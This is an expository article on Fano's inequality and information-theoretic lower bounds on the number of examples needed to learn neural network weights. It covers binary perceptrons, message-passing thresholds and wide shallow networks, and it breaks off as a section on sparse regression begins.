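# Fano's inequality and the minimum data needed to learn the weights of a deep neural network

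## How Fano's inequality gives a minimum sample size

Fano's inequality is a theorem of information theory that gives a lower bound on the probability of error when someone uses data to guess which of several candidates produced them. If there are many candidates and the data carry little information about which one is right, every method of guessing will often be wrong. Robert Fano, an electrical engineer, derived the inequality in the early 1950s while teaching a doctoral seminar at MIT, and later included it in his 1961 textbook *Transmission of Information*.

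Engineers used the inequality to find limits on how fast messages can pass through a noisy channel. Statisticians began to apply it to estimation in the 1970s. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) lists twenty kinds of problem in which it has since produced impossibility results, from group testing to the reconstruction of evolutionary trees. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Feed-Forward Fully-Connected Deep Networks* (Yang and Honorio, 2020) treats the weights of a neural network as the unknown. The inequality then gives a number of training examples below which no method can reliably identify the weights, whatever its computing power.

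### Weights, samples and information

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, adds another vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result, though the last layer usually omits the nonlinear function. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects all the entries of these matrices and added vectors into one list of parameters. The added vectors are strictly "biases", but the whole list is commonly called the weights. A network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of five units and one output has (10 + 1) · 5 + (5 + 1) · 1 = 61 parameters.

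Training chooses a network's weights using a sample of n examples, each typically an input paired with a label. Suppose that a "true" network with fixed weights produced the labels, perhaps with some noise. How large must n be for an observer who knows the architecture and has the sample to work out those weights?

Fano's inequality in its basic form needs a finite list of possibilities, but weights usually range over a continuum. A proof therefore fixes M candidate weight settings, called the *hypothesis class*, and assumes the true one is equally likely to be any of them. V denotes the true hypothesis, S the training sample and G the guess. An *estimator* is any procedure, however slow, that maps S to G. *Exact recovery* means G = V, so a close guess still counts as an error. The inequality depends on M through log M, the *log-cardinality* of the class. If each of k weights can take q values,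 then M = q^k and log M = k log q, so the log-cardinality grows in proportion to the number of weights.

Entropy measures the observer's uncertainty. For a random quantity V that takes the value v with probability P(v), it is

H(V) = Σ P(v) log(1/P(v)).

A quantity known in advance has entropy zero, and one that is uniform over M values has entropy log M, the most that M values allow. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits; one bit is log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy H(V | S) is the uncertainty about V that remains, on average, after the observer has seen S. The difference,

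I(V; S) = H(V) − H(V | S),

is the *mutual information*: the average reduction in uncertainty that the sample brings. With eight equally likely hypotheses the initial uncertainty is three bits, and a sample that always rules out exactly four of them, leaving the rest equally likely, carries one bit.

The remaining quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, which compares two distributions P and Q of the same data:

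D(P‖Q) = average, over data drawn from P, of log(P/Q).

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* (Scarlett, 2024) explains that n independent draws from Q match the proportions of P with probability roughly e^(−nD(P‖Q)). When the divergence is small, it therefore takes many draws to tell the two distributions apart. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²).

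### The inequality and its proof

For V uniform over M hypotheses, and for every estimator, Fano's inequality reads

P(G ≠ V) ≥ 1 − (I(V; S) + log 2) / log M.

Here log M is the uncertainty about V before seeing the data, and I(V; S) is how much the data reduce it. The error probability can be small only if the two are nearly equal.

The proof begins with an error indicator E, which equals 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let p be the probability that E = 1. Anyone who knows V and G knows E too, so adding E to the description of V changes nothing: H(V | G) = H(V, E | G). The chain rule for entropy splits the joint uncertainty into two parts:

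H(V, E | G) = H(E | G) + H(V | G, E).

The term H(E | G) is at most H(E), because extra knowledge cannot raise uncertainty on average, and H(E) is the entropy of a coin with bias p, namely h(p) = p log(1/p) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − p)). As for H(V | G, E), when the guess is right V equals G and no uncertainty remains. When it is wrong, which happens with probability p, V is one of the other M − 1 hypotheses, and the uncertainty is at most log(M − 1). Hence

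H(V | G) ≤ h(p) + p log(M − 1).

This is the full form of the inequality, and it holds even when V is not uniform. Scarlett and Cevher explain that someone who knows the guess could determine V by asking whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other values is correct.

For uniform V the left side equals log M − I(V; G). Replacing h(p) by its largest possible value, log 2, and M − 1 by M gives log M − I(V; G) ≤ log 2 + p log M, and solving for p gives

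p ≥ 1 − (I(V; G) + log 2) / log M.

This bound still depends on the estimator through G, which we can remove with the *data-processing inequality*. The estimator has access to V only through the sample S, so G adds no information about V once S is known. Therefore H(V | G) ≥ H(V | G, S) = H(V | S), which means I(V; G) ≤ I(V; S). Replacing I(V; G) with I(V; S) can only lower the right side, and gives the inequality as stated. The right side no longer depends on the estimator, so the bound applies to gradient descent, exhaustive search over all M candidates and any other method.

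In the full form of the inequality, these steps may lose nothing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), which applies the inequality to errors of language models, states that equality holds when every guess has the same probability of being right and a wrong guess leaves all the other candidates equally likely. Any loss arises because some guesses are more reliable than others, or because a wrong guess still narrows down the truth, as it does when an estimator confuses each hypothesis with only a few close neighbors.

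Most generalizations start from a shorter proof. This proof compares the actual pair (V, G) with an imaginary pair in which G has the same distribution but is independent of V. The guess is right with probability 1 − p in the actual pair and 1/M in the imaginary one. The KL divergence between the two joint distributions is I(V; G). Reducing each pair to a bit that records whether the guess is right cannot increase the divergence, so a coin with bias 1 − p has divergence at most I(V; G) from a coin with bias 1/M. Writing out this bound gives the full inequality again. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) replaces the right-or-wrong bit with a random bit whose chance of being 1 is any bounded function of the loss. This version allows divergences other than KL, bounds the size of rare large losses, and covers learners whose actions influence which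 data they see.

### From information to a number of examples

Suppose the n examples are independent once V is fixed. The information in the whole sample is then at most the sum of the information in the separate examples. The reason is that the entropy of the sample is at most the sum of the entropies of its examples, while, given V, the two are equal. If no single example carries more than c nats about V, then I(V; S) ≤ nc, and the error probability is at least 1 − (nc + log 2)/log M. An estimator that errs with probability at most δ therefore needs

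n ≥ ((1 − δ) log M − log 2) / c.

For a large class of M candidates, the minimum sample size is essentially log M divided by c, the information per example. The total for n examples, nc, is often an overestimate because examples can contain overlapping information. The true information also never exceeds log M, while nc grows without limit as n increases.

If the distribution of the inputs does not depend on the weights, the inputs alone carry no information about V, so c only has to bound the information a label gives about V once its input is known. Scarlett and Cevher prove that the sum is still a valid bound when the learner picks each input after seeing earlier labels, although its terms are then often harder to analyze.

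The crudest way to find c is to look only at the label. A yes-or-no label has at most one bit of entropy, so c = log 2 always works, and identifying one of M hypotheses with error at most δ takes at least (1 − δ) log₂ M − 1 labels. If noise independently flips each label with probability ε, c falls to log 2 − h(ε), the *capacity* of the corresponding communication channel. A flip rate of 11 percent leaves half a bit per label, and a rate of 40 percent leaves about 0.03 bits. Capacity is the most information a label could convey, whatever the hypotheses are, so it overstates the information when the candidates agree on nearly every input.

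KL divergence takes that agreement into account. The information in one example is exactly the average, over hypotheses v, of the divergence of the example's distribution P_v from the mixture of all M distributions. The mixture is awkward to compute with, but putting any other distribution Q in its place can only raise the average. Letting Q be each P_w in turn and averaging over w gives

I(V; Z) ≤ (1/M²) Σ D(P_v‖P_w), summed over all pairs v, w,

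where Z is a single example. For real-valued labels with Gaussian noise, each term is the mean squared difference between the two candidates' predictions, divided by 2σ². Candidates whose predictions nearly coincide thus give a very small c. The same bound applies to the sample as a whole, and Jiao and colleagues point out that it then needs no independence; independence enters only when the divergence for n examples becomes n times the divergence for one.

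A *covering* helps when the hypotheses fall into groups. Suppose there are N reference distributions such that each hypothesis's distribution of a single example lies within divergence r of at least one of them. Then I(V; S) ≤ log N + nr. To prove this, let Q be the equal mixture of the N references for the whole sample. Q is everywhere at least 1/N times each reference, so using Q in place of the nearest reference adds at most log N to the divergence. For example, suppose 2^20 hypotheses form 32 groups, each within 0.001 bits per example of its reference. A thousand examples carry at most 5 + 1 = 6 bits about V, so the error probability is at least 1 − (6 + 1)/20 = 0.65. Bounding I(V; S) by the average pairwise divergence could give a much weaker result, because that bound also multiplies the differences between groups by n. Scarlett and Cevher report that, in their experience, coverings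 of the whole parameter space mainly help in infinite-dimensional problems such as density estimation, and that a handpicked set of close hypotheses usually works better for vectors and matrices.

### Twenty bits at half a bit per example

Take a class of 2^20 hypotheses, about a million, such as the settings of twenty weights with two possible values each. Let each example carry at most half a bit, as a yes-or-no label does under an 11 percent flip rate. In bits, the inequality becomes

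P(G ≠ V) ≥ 1 − (n/2 + 1)/20.

With n = 10 examples, every estimator errs with probability at least 0.7. This lower bound falls to 1 − 10/20 = 1/2 at n = 18 and is below 1/2 from n = 19 on. It reaches 0.2 at n = 30 and zero at n = 38. The full form of the inequality stays above zero for slightly larger n, and at n = 38 it still gives a lower bound of about 4 percent.

With a different c, the same class needs a very different sample size. If the labels are real numbers with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the candidates' predictions have a root-mean-square difference of 0.2, the average divergence is 0.02 nats per example. Since log M is 13.86 nats, the error probability is at least 1/2 for every n up to 311.

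Fano's inequality gives only a necessary condition, which information theorists call a *converse*. Scarlett contrasts it with an *achievability* result, which gives an algorithm that succeeds with a given number of examples. The calculation for yes-or-no labels doesn't show that 19 examples are enough, or 38, or a thousand. If two of the million hypotheses produced identical data, no estimator could tell them apart, but the half-bit calculation would give the same result. Even when the data contain enough information, extracting it may take an impractical amount of computation. Scarlett warns that gaps of this kind are common, and that in data problems researchers often have to settle for upper and lower bounds that agree only in how they scale.

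At the threshold, Fano's inequality guarantees an error probability of only 1/2, but the true error probability can be much closer to 1. In the example with flipped labels, where the threshold is 18 samples, any particular string of 18 labels has probability at most 0.89^18 under any hypothesis and for any fixed inputs. There are 2^18 strings, and the best guess for each string is right for only one of 2^20 equally likely hypotheses. The chance of success is therefore at most 2^18 · 0.89^18 / 2^20, or about 3 percent, so every estimator fails at least about 97 percent of the time.

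Fano's inequality gives what information theorists call a *weak converse*. Reaching error δ requires about (1 − δ)n* examples, where n* is the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the information per example, so the requirement falls as the tolerated error grows. A *strong converse* requires about n* examples for every δ below 1, so with slightly fewer than n* the error is already near 1. Scarlett and Cevher list the weak converse among the main limitations of Fano's inequality, along with its weakness at small sample sizes, and refer to other techniques that avoid the weak converse. The two converses differ by a constant factor, which does not change how the required sample size scales with the number of weights.

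### From naming a hypothesis to estimating within a distance

Exact recovery is too strict a criterion for real-valued weights, so the usual goal is an estimate close to the true weights. Performance is usually measured by the *minimax risk*, which is the expected error of the best estimator on its worst-case hypothesis. Fano's inequality lower-bounds this risk using a *packing*, a set of hypotheses in which every two are at least a distance ε apart.

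Given a packing of M weight settings, turn any estimate into a guess by rounding it to the nearest member. If the estimate lies within ε/2 of the true member, the triangle inequality puts every other member more than ε/2 away, and the rounding names the right one. A wrong name therefore implies a miss of at least ε/2. Since Fano's inequality forces wrong names with a certain probability, it forces misses of that size with at least the same probability. For squared error the result is

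minimax risk ≥ (ε²/4) · (1 − (I(V; S) + log 2)/log M).

A larger ε increases the error from choosing the wrong hypothesis, but it also makes the hypotheses easier to tell apart. In many problems the information per example grows like κε² for some constant κ. Setting the bracket equal to 1/2 then gives ε² = (½ log M − log 2)/(κn), and the risk is at least ε²/8. The squared error therefore cannot fall faster than (log M)/n.

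Scarlett and Cevher describe choosing the packing as something of an art. One can write down a set of hypotheses that look hard to distinguish, show that a random set has the required spacing with positive probability, or pack as many hypotheses into the space as will fit. Too few hypotheses make log M small, while too many are so close together that confusing two of them causes little error.

Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, found a way to do without the packing. Choose any distance on the hypothesis class and a tolerance t, and let N(t) be the largest number of hypotheses within distance t of any single one, itself included. For V uniform over M hypotheses,

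P(distance between G and V exceeds t) ≥ 1 − (I(V; S) + log 2) / log(M/N(t)),

provided that the hypotheses outside any neighborhood of radius t always outnumber the largest such neighborhood. The proof follows the earlier one, with E now marking a miss by more than t. When E = 0, V is no longer certain, but it is one of at most N(t) hypotheses, which leaves uncertainty of at most log N(t). The ratio M/N(t) is roughly the number of distinguishable regions in the class, and the estimator has to find only the right region. With t = 0 every neighborhood contains a single hypothesis, and the original inequality returns.

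In the example of 20 two-valued weights, allowing a few wrong weights lowers the minimum sample size that Fano's inequality gives. The distance between two settings is the number of weights on which they differ. If up to two wrong weights are allowed, each setting has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 settings within that distance, and the 20 bits used for exact recovery fall to log₂(2^20/211), or about 12.3 bits. At half a bit per example, every estimator gets more than two weights wrong with probability at least 1/2 up to n = 10, compared with n = 18 for exact recovery. Allowing five wrong weights lowers this limit to n = 3. Almost all of the minimum sample size in this small class therefore comes from requiring the last few weights to be right.

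Another version applies to a parameter that is uniform over a continuous region, and uses volumes instead of counts. N(t) becomes the largest volume of the region within distance t of a single point, so the parameter doesn't need to be discretized. Braun and Pokutta (2015) derived both the discrete and continuous versions from a more general result in *An information diffusion Fano inequality*. Chen and coauthors (2016) extended the inequality to hypotheses with unequal prior probabilities. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) presents this extension alongside the continuous version, which it generalizes. Allowing unequal probabilities matters because log M badly overstates the initial uncertainty when a few hypotheses hold most of the probability.

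Relaxing the goal makes the problem easier only in some cases. *Recovery thresholds for hidden weighted sparse graphs* (2026) uses the distance-based inequality to bound the minimum data needed to recover almost all the edges of a graph hidden in noise. An estimator can achieve this bound when the family of graphs is uniformly sparse. Some distributions of the data produce a sharp all-or-nothing transition, while for others the best achievable overlap with the true graph shrinks in proportion to the KL divergence.

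### Two hypotheses

For the smallest possible class, M = 2, the short form of Fano's inequality gives no useful bound because its right side, 1 − (I + log 2)/log 2, is never positive. The full form still gives h(p) ≥ log 2 − I(V; S). A more common tool in this case is the *two-point method* of the statistician Lucien Le Cam, which uses only two hypotheses that are hard to tell apart. It measures the overlap of their data distributions P₁ and P₂ directly, by the *affinity* 1 − ½‖P₁ − P₂‖₁, where ‖P₁ − P₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible samples. *paper a (long time period)* (2009), a blog post on an essay by the statistician Bin Yu about such lower bounds, gives this definition. Affinity ranges from 0, when the distributions have no sample in common, to 1, when they are identical. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, the best possible test errs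 with probability equal to half the affinity.

One example is estimating a number from n measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If two candidate values are σ/√n apart, the KL divergence between the distributions of the two samples is n · (σ²/n)/(2σ²) = 1/2. Pinsker's inequality bounds ½‖P₁ − P₂‖₁ by the square root of half the divergence, which is 1/2 here. The affinity is then at least 1/2, and every test errs with probability at least 1/4. By the rounding argument, every estimator is off by at least σ/(2√n) with probability at least 1/4 on one of the two values, so its worst expected squared error is at least σ²/(16n). The average of the measurements has expected squared error σ²/n, so the lower bound depends on n and σ in the right way but is 16 times smaller than the error the average achieves.

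A single application of the two-point method compares only two hypotheses, so its bound has no term that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. As a result, it often fails to show that the required sample size grows with the number of weights. Fano's method shows this growth by considering many hypotheses at once, and Assouad's lemma, another classical tool, does so by combining many two-way tests.

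### Why a small class bounds a large one

The hypothesis classes in such proofs are often tiny and artificial next to the set of all weight settings that an architecture allows, but the bounds still apply to the worst case over that larger set. Any estimator's worst error over all weight settings is at least its worst error over the small class, because a maximum over fewer cases cannot be larger. That, in turn, is at least its average error over the small class, which Fano's inequality bounds from below. Jiao and colleagues stress that the random index V is only a device for computing this average, and that the original problem does not assume the true parameter to be random. If no estimator can succeed on the small class even when given the list of candidates, none can succeed on every weight setting without it.

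The same argument applies to assumptions about noise. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026) treats data that an adversary may partly corrupt, and takes its lower bound from clean data with Gaussian noise. The bound carries over because the adversary may choose to corrupt nothing and the model allows Gaussian noise. A lower bound proved for a special case carries over only to models that include that case, so a bound proved with Gaussian noise does not apply to a model that permits only bounded noise. For that setting, Jiao and colleagues use the Gaussian bound only to compare rates.

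The argument shows that each estimator has at least one hard weight setting, but not that a typical setting in the larger set is hard. The hard setting may be one that no real training process would produce. For example, if each of twenty weights can take two values, there are about a million possible settings, which together have zero volume in the twenty-dimensional space of real-valued weights. An estimator could fail on most of these settings and succeed on nearly every other setting in that space without contradicting Fano's inequality. For a single fixed network there is no lower bound, because an estimator that ignores the sample and always outputs that network's weights is correct when those are the true weights.

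## A single neuron with binary weights

A neuron whose weights can only be +1 or −1 has finitely many settings, so Fano's inequality applies to it without a handpicked hypothesis class. Suppose the neuron is a *perceptron* with N weights w₁, …, w_N, which takes an input x of N numbers and outputs the sign of the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N. The entries of each input are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and the observer sees every input with its label. If the true weights are equally likely to be any of the 2^N settings, a lower bound on the error holds for the average neuron, not only for the worst one.

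### At most one bit per label

The log-cardinality of the class is N bits, and a yes-or-no label carries at most one. For N = 1,000, Fano's inequality therefore becomes

P(G ≠ V) ≥ 1 − (n + 1)/1000.

Every estimator errs with probability at least 1/2 when given 499 or fewer examples, and reducing that probability to 1 percent takes at least 989 examples.

Counting label strings, as in the example with twenty weights, gives a stronger bound than Fano's inequality. Without noise, the chance of success is at most 2^n/2^1000, or 2^(n−1000). With 990 examples, that is about one in a thousand, while Fano's inequality shows only that the error probability is at least about 1 percent. Reliable recovery therefore needs about N examples, and with noticeably fewer, recovery is practically impossible.

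### Noise and precision

The figure of N examples depends on what the observer sees. If noise flips each label with probability 0.1, the capacity falls to 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per label, and identifying the 1,000 weights reliably takes at least 1,000/0.531, or about 1,880 examples.

Now let the observer see the weighted sum itself, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. For a given input, the sum varies across the weight settings with variance x₁² + … + x_N², which averages N. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the largest entropy, so one output carries on average at most

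½ log₂(1 + N) = ½ log₂ 1001 ≈ 4.98 bits.

The minimum drops to about 200 examples, a fifth of the number of weights. It also depends on the scale of the output. Many papers divide the weighted sum by √N to keep its variance at 1. If the noise still has variance 1, each output carries at most ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, less than the 1 bit a noiseless sign can carry, and the minimum rises to 2,000 examples.

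Without noise, a single example can be enough to learn every weight. For any two different weight settings w and w′, the outputs on a random Gaussian input x differ by (w − w′)·x, a normal random variable with positive variance, which equals zero with probability 0. There are finitely many pairs of settings, so with probability 1 all 2^1000 outputs are different, and one output identifies the weights. This is consistent with Fano's inequality because a real number of unlimited precision can carry any number of bits.

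In practice, the precision of the output is limited. Most of the 2^1000 possible sums lie within about a hundred of zero, so neighboring sums are typically around 10^(−299) apart. If a computer stores each output in 64 bits, each example provides at most 64 bits of information about the weights, so the minimum is 16 examples. If the input entries are +1 or −1 instead of Gaussian, the sum is a whole number with an entropy of about 6.03 bits, so the minimum is 166 examples even if the sum is recorded exactly.

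| What the observer sees | Most bits per example | Minimum examples for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum divided by √N, noise variance 1 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| Sign, flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.53 | 1,880 |
| Sign | 1 | 1,000 |
| Sum, noise variance 1 | 4.98 | 200 |
| Exact sum, inputs of +1 or −1 | 6.03 | 166 |
| Sum of Gaussian inputs, stored in 64 bits | 64 | 16 |
| Exact sum of Gaussian inputs | unlimited | 1 |

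All seven rows describe the same 1,000 weights. The number of weights determines how much the observer has to learn, but noise and precision change the minimum sample size by a factor of 2,000.

### The exact threshold for sign labels

Around 1990, physicists calculated the true threshold for noise-free signs. They treated the weight settings as states of a physical system with many interacting parts and used the *replica method*, a non-rigorous technique from the theory of disordered magnets. Györgyi (1990) found that a neuron with binary weights goes abruptly from partly accurate to perfect predictions at about 1.25N examples. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), by Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, reported the same kind of jump for discrete weights. When the weights vary continuously and the training error is a smooth function of them, the prediction error instead falls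 gradually, in proportion to 1/n.

Baum and Lyuu proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991) that, for inputs with entries of +1 or −1, the true weights are almost certainly the only ones that fit all the labels when there are 2.0821N examples. Lyuu and Rivin lowered the figure to 1.448N in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* by showing that above this point the expected number of wrong weight settings that fit the data goes to zero.

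A short calculation gives the same constant. A setting that differs from the truth in k weights disagrees with it on a fraction θ/π of random inputs, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors and cos θ = 1 − 2k/N. It therefore fits all n labels with probability (1 − θ/π)^n. There are "N choose k" such settings, so the expected number of wrong settings that survive is

Σ (N choose k) · (1 − θ/π)^n, summed over k from 1 to N.

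Settings very close to the true weights are easy to rule out. With N = 1,000, a setting with one wrong weight disagrees with the true weights on 2 percent of inputs, and its chance of fitting 1,249 labels is about 10^(−11). Settings with half their weights wrong are the most numerous, but each new label rules out half of them. The hardest to eliminate have about 15 percent of their weights wrong. They disagree with the true weights on a quarter of inputs, and their expected number starts to shrink only at 1.448N labels.

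The true threshold is lower because the expected number of wrong settings can be large even when a typical sample leaves none. This happens between 1.249N and 1.448N examples, where a few unusual samples leave enormous numbers of wrong settings and raise the average. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the replica formula for the typical case. Evaluating it numerically puts the threshold at 1.249N, or 1,249 examples for 1,000 weights.

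### Where the missing quarter comes from

The bound of N examples assumes that every label provides a full bit of information. A noise-free label does so only if the observer cannot predict it better than chance. By the chain rule for entropy, the information in the whole sample is the sum of the uncertainties about each label, given the inputs and all earlier labels. The first label is equally likely to take either value, so it provides a full bit. Later, most of the weight settings that still fit the data agree on the next label, so observing it provides less information.

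The formula that Barbier and colleagues proved makes it possible to follow this loss. It describes the observer's knowledge by an *overlap* q, the average product of a true weight and the corresponding weight in a setting drawn at random from those that still fit. The overlap is 0 when the observer knows nothing and 1 when the weights are known exactly. For n = αN examples, q satisfies a pair of equations:

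q = average of tanh(r + √r Z),

r = α/(1 − q) · average of φ(u)² / (Φ(u)Φ(−u)), with u = Z√(q/(1 − q)).

Here Z is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative distribution function Φ, and r is a signal-to-noise ratio. The observer knows each weight as well as if they had seen it once through Gaussian noise at that ratio. Solving the equations for N = 1,000 gives the following.

| Examples already seen | Chance of predicting the next label | Bits in the next label | Total bits so far |
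|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 300 | 64% | 0.91 | 290 |
| 600 | 70% | 0.82 | 550 |
| 900 | 75% | 0.72 | 780 |
| 1,200 | 80% | 0.60 | 970 |

The total reaches 1,000 bits at about 1,249 examples, an average of 0.80 bits per label. At that point the sample contains enough information to identify the weights, and q jumps from about 0.69 to 1. Just below the threshold, the best guess for each weight is right about 89 percent of the time, but the chance of getting all 1,000 right is negligible.

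The bound of N examples is exact if the labels stay unpredictable until n reaches N. Barbier and colleagues give an example called the *symmetric door*. This neuron outputs +1 when the weighted sum, divided by √N, is more than K from zero, and −1 otherwise. With K ≈ 0.6745, the two labels are equally common. Flipping the sign of every weight leaves the labels unchanged, so the observer can recover the weights only up to an overall sign. While n is below N, even the best predictor does no better than guessing, so every label carries a full bit and the threshold is exactly N. The gap between N and 1.249N for the ordinary neuron therefore comes from counting a full bit for each label when the labels are partly redundant, not from Fano's inequality itself.

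### What efficient algorithms achieve

At 1,249 examples, only one weight setting fits the data, but finding it by exhaustive search could require checking up to 2^1000 candidates. The best efficient method in the analysis by Barbier and colleagues is *generalized approximate message passing* (GAMP). It keeps an estimated mean and variance for each weight, and repeatedly compares the resulting predictions with the labels and uses the errors to update the estimates. Each round takes little more computation than multiplying the weights by the matrix of inputs.

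For large N, iterating the pair of equations above, starting from almost no information about the weights, tracks the progress of GAMP. Between 1.249N and 1.493N examples, the equations have one solution at q = 1, which describes what an ideal observer achieves, and another at a lower q. GAMP reaches the lower solution first and stops there, so it recovers the weights only from about 1.493N examples, where that solution disappears. With 1,250 examples and 1,000 weights, an ideal observer predicts every new label correctly, while GAMP gets about one in five wrong.

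For the symmetric door the gap is wider. GAMP does no better than guessing until it has about 1.36N examples, and it needs 1.566N to recover the weights. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this task, and it learned the rule only approximately, even with far more examples than GAMP needed. On the ordinary binary neuron, a carefully tuned logistic regression also failed to predict perfectly near GAMP's threshold.

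Barbier and colleagues call the interval between the two thresholds the *hard phase*. In 2017 they knew of no efficient algorithm that beats GAMP there, and they tended to think that none exists. That conjecture fails when the output is a real number given to high enough precision, on the order of N² bits, because lattice-reduction algorithms can then recover binary weights from a single example in polynomial time. These algorithms need that precision, so they don't help with a one-bit label.

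### Networks with a wide hidden layer

The same group has since extended the analysis to networks with many neurons. A *teacher* network with random weights labels the examples, and a *student* with the same architecture tries to reproduce the teacher. The student knows the distribution of the teacher's weights but not their values, and makes the best predictions that the data allow. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies teachers with d inputs and one hidden layer of k neurons, where k grows in proportion to d. Such a network has about kd weights, so the relevant sample sizes are proportional to d². The results depend on the replica method and an assumption that the outputs are jointly Gaussian, and they agree closely with simulations.

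The theory predicts two phases. With few examples, the student learns certain combinations of the teacher's weights but none of the individual weights, and its error is the same whether the teacher's weights are ±1 or Gaussian. Past a threshold, individual student neurons begin to line up with individual teacher neurons, which Barbier and colleagues call *specialisation*. In one worked case, the hidden neurons use the ReLU function max(0, x), the weights are Gaussian, k = d/2, the noise variance is 0.1 and all output weights are equal. Specialisation begins at n ≈ 5.54d², or about 11 examples per weight. For d = 150, that is roughly 125,000 examples for 11,250 weights.

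The Fano bound for a similar network is much lower. If the hidden weights were ±1 instead of Gaussian, specifying a network in the class would take d²/2 bits. Each output would provide at most about 1.07 bits at this noise level, so learning the weights would require at least about 0.47d² examples. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a Gaussian weight has no finite number of bits and specialisation is only the start of recovery.

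Expanding the teacher's function into parts of increasing degree shows why recovery starts so late. The linear part depends on d numbers, which d² examples determine almost perfectly. The quadratic part depends on a d × d matrix, which the student learns gradually. The cubic part depends on about d³ numbers, far too many to learn one by one from d² examples. Until the student finds the weights that generate these numbers, the cubic and higher-degree parts act like extra noise on the labels.

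Before specialisation, the student predicts as well as the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, point out that this already beats kernel methods, which fit a weighted combination of features fixed in advance. If the activation function is odd, as tanh is, there is no quadratic part to learn, so the error stays constant as examples are added until it drops suddenly at the threshold. If the activation is purely quadratic and the weights are Gaussian, specialisation never happens, because rotating the hidden weights leaves the function unchanged.

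Neurons with large output weights specialise first, since they affect the labels most. Barbier and colleagues also analysed deeper teachers and found that learning spreads from the layer nearest the input towards the output. In a network with two hidden layers of width d/2, tanh activations and Gaussian output weights, the second layer's weights first become recoverable at about 2.8d² examples, after the first layer has begun to specialise.

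### One hidden neuron at a time

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, give a condition for each hidden neuron separately. They consider a class of activation functions that includes all odd ones. If neuron i has output weight v_i, the noise has variance Δ and the student's current prediction error is ε, the neuron's weights become recoverable when

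(n/d) · v_i² / (Δ + ε) > λ,

where λ depends only on the activation function. The error ε counts as noise because the student does not yet know what the other neurons contribute.

Fano's inequality leads to a condition of the same form. Suppose an observer already knows every other neuron, and the d weights of neuron i are each ±1/√d, so the observer has d bits left to learn. If the neuron's output has variance s², each label carries at most ½ ln(1 + v_i²s²/Δ) nats about these weights, which is less than v_i²s²/(2Δ). Reliable recovery therefore takes at least about 1.39Δd/(v_i²s²) examples. Like the threshold, this bound grows with d and with 1/v_i², but it does not depend on ε because the observer already knows everything else.

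When output weights differ greatly, the total number of weights does not predict the required sample size well. Suppose the output weights v_i shrink like i^(−β) with β above 1/2. Nguyen and Barbier find that the number of recoverable neurons grows like (n/d)^(1/(2β)), and that the last of the k neurons becomes recoverable when n is of order k^(2β)d. With β = 1, k = 100 and d = 200, the network has 20,000 hidden weights, but recovering every neuron takes on the order of k²d, or two million, samples. Predictions are good with far fewer samples, because the neurons not yet recovered contribute little to the output. With a second hidden layer, nothing is learnable until n is of the order of the first layer's width times d.

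These thresholds come from a heuristic argument that treats the contribution of the other neurons as Gaussian noise. Simulations match the predicted errors and overlaps, but they started with the recoverable neurons set to the teacher's values, so they do not independently test how many neurons are recoverable.

### Training wide networks in practice

Finding the specialised solution can be far harder than showing that it exists. For output weights that take only a few values, Barbier and colleagues tested a Monte Carlo sampler and Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. Starting from random weights, both quickly reached an error close to that of the unspecialised phase and then stalled, even with enough data for specialisation. The number of steps needed to escape grew exponentially with d. When the hidden weights were ±1, their sampler found the specialised solution only if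 it started near the teacher's weights. For Gaussian output weights, the tests were inconclusive.

With ReLU neurons, Adam stalled at twice the lowest error possible without specialisation. A student five times as wide as the teacher reached about 6/5 of that minimum, which is the error from averaging five independent samples from the unspecialised phase. The extra width improved the predictions but did not bring the student's weights any closer to the teacher's.

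Adam does better when the output weights follow a power law. Nguyen and Barbier trained students of different widths and found that the best width was close to the number of recoverable neurons, because wider students fitted noise in the directions they could not learn. At that width, the error fell with n at nearly the theoretical rate. Even with the largest samples, though, the 5 percent or so of the teacher's neurons with the smallest output weights remained unlearned. The experiments could not show whether this was a limit on efficient algorithms or a result of the training settings.

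## Finding the relevant inputs in sparse linear regression

A linear regression model is a single neuron that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, plus noise, without applying a nonlinear function. It is *sparse* when most of the weights are zero, so only a few inputs matter. Finding those inputs is a classic statistical problem called *support recovery*. It arises in choosing variables for a regression and in compressive sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements.

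Suppose there are p candidate inputs, k of them are relevant, and every relevant input has the same weight β. If S is the set of relevant inputs, each example has the output

y = β · (sum of x_j over all j in S) + w,

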